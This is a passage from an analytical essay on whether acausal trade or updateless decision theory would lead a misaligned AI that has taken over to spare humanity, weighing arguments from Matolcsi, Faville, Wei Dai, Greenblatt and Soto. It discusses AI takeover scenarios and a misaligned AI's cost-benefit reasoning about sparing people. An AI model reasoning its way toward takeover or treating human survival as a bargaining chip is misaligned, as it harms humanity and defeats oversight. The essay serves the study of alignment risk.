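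In a symmetric version of Nesov's puzzle, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 either way, and people who always refuse get nothing. Even someone who cares only about the real world therefore has a good reason to be someone who pays, and replacing the coin with a digit of pi doesn't change that. But a misaligned AI that spares humanity in a world where alignment is hard can expect no comparable reward.

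The payers' motives are also weaker than before. Matolcsi wants to save his friends in failed branches, but if nearly every branch succeeds, there are hardly any to save. He would mostly be paying for people in a world that was never possible, and someone who would gladly pay to save real people could reasonably refuse. For the trade to work, the misaligned AI therefore has to expect the survivors, or the aligned AI acting for them, to pay out of loyalty to an agreement that helped almost no one.

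### An AI that cares about impossible worlds

An AI that values paperclips in every branch has enough reason to accept payment from real survivors, but not from payers who would exist only if the logical facts were different, because no branch contains their paperclips. To accept payment from them, the AI must either value paperclips in logically impossible worlds or follow the policy it would have chosen before it knew the logical facts.

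One commenter told Matolcsi that the trade needs neither simulations nor a multiverse, as long as the agents are more or less updateless and start from reasonable beliefs. Matolcsi deferred to the commenter on whether the other worlds have to exist. Updatelessness is a lot to assume, though. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, wrote in the same discussion that he no longer fully endorses it, though he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows. If he follows something like it in the future, he expects to do so because it seems right at the time, not because of a past commitment. He was even less in favor of building it into AIs, because they might then never abandon it.

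The participant he was answering cared only about the real world and saw no independent reason to follow a plan that an earlier self would have preferred. Dai found this puzzling because, if only one world is real, your later self knows more about which one it is, so it seems strange for your earlier self to want to overrule it. The participant replied that the two selves have different incentives. Once the driver has taken you to the cash machine, you are better off keeping your money, but earlier you were better off if the driver expected you to pay. Anthony DiGiovanni argued at greater length in 2024 that agents can rationally act on new evidence even when an earlier self would have chosen a different policy.

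If people who have studied these problems for years disagree about ordinary coins, it is hard to be confident that a misaligned AI will pay on a logical one. Faville was unsure how strongly AIs built on Earth would converge on updatelessness.

An AI might avoid the question by committing before it knows how hard alignment is, as Matolcsi asks. But it would already know that humanity had failed. In the earlier example where alignment is either easy or hard, that knowledge alone lowered the probability that alignment was easy to about one in four billion, so everything the survivors own would be too little to pay the AI. The AI would have to set aside the fact that it had taken over as well as the logical facts.

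Greenblatt noticed another problem with early commitments. An AI gives up the most by sparing humanity during the takeover and immediately afterward, when it may not yet be very good at predicting what distant agents would do. An AI that doesn't yet know how hard alignment was may therefore also be unable to tell whether an aligned superintelligence would compensate it. By the time it can predict that well, it will probably also know how hard alignment was.

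### Which facts to ignore, and whose odds to use

Faville's cutoff has to come before the takeover, or the physical record will show that humanity failed. Even an earlier cutoff can reveal a lot about the logical facts, because the results of training runs contain facts about how training works. If alignment is hard, each additional year of recorded research should make that easier to infer. A cutoff today might leave P at 15%, while one a few years later might reduce it to 0.1% and raise the necessary payment from about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup>. The AI could demand a larger payment by insisting on the later date, and humanity's side would prefer the earlier one. The parties can't discuss it, so each would have to predict which date the other considers natural.

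The AI would also have to use these facts in its other work while ignoring them when it decides whether to trade. Knowing how training generalizes would help it build successors that share its goals, but from the same knowledge it could also infer that its makers never had much chance. Soares's account allows an agent to know a fact without acting on it, so this selective use isn't contradictory, but it is a very specific habit for an AI to acquire by accident.

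Both sides also need similar starting beliefs. Two parties betting on a photon can get their odds from quantum mechanics, but no physical measure fixes the odds of a logical fact. Even two logical inductors can disagree for a long time before their probabilities converge. If the survivors put the chance that alignment was easy at 15%, they might consider it fair to give the AI 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> of their resources. An AI that put that chance at one in a million, because it started from different beliefs, would want 1%.

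Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness leaves most problems of this sort unsolved. An agent that commits before learning something gives up adapting to what it learns, and whether this is worthwhile depends on its starting beliefs. Agents with different starting beliefs can each commit to a policy that looks good to them, and those policies can conflict.

Faville has made a related point about threats. An agent can try to discourage threats by refusing to give in no matter what the other side does, but the other side can equally decide to make threats no matter how the first agent responds. Updatelessness doesn't determine which side should back down.

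An AI that took counterlogical payers seriously would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Besides humans who would have paid it to spare the Earth, it would have to consider beings who would have paid it to do something else with the Earth, and beings who would have punished it for sparing anyone. Matolcsi expected few rival bidders for our planet because hardly anyone else has anything here they want to protect. But he was thinking of AIs that exist somewhere in the multiverse, and there could be many more bidders among AIs that don't exist anywhere in it.
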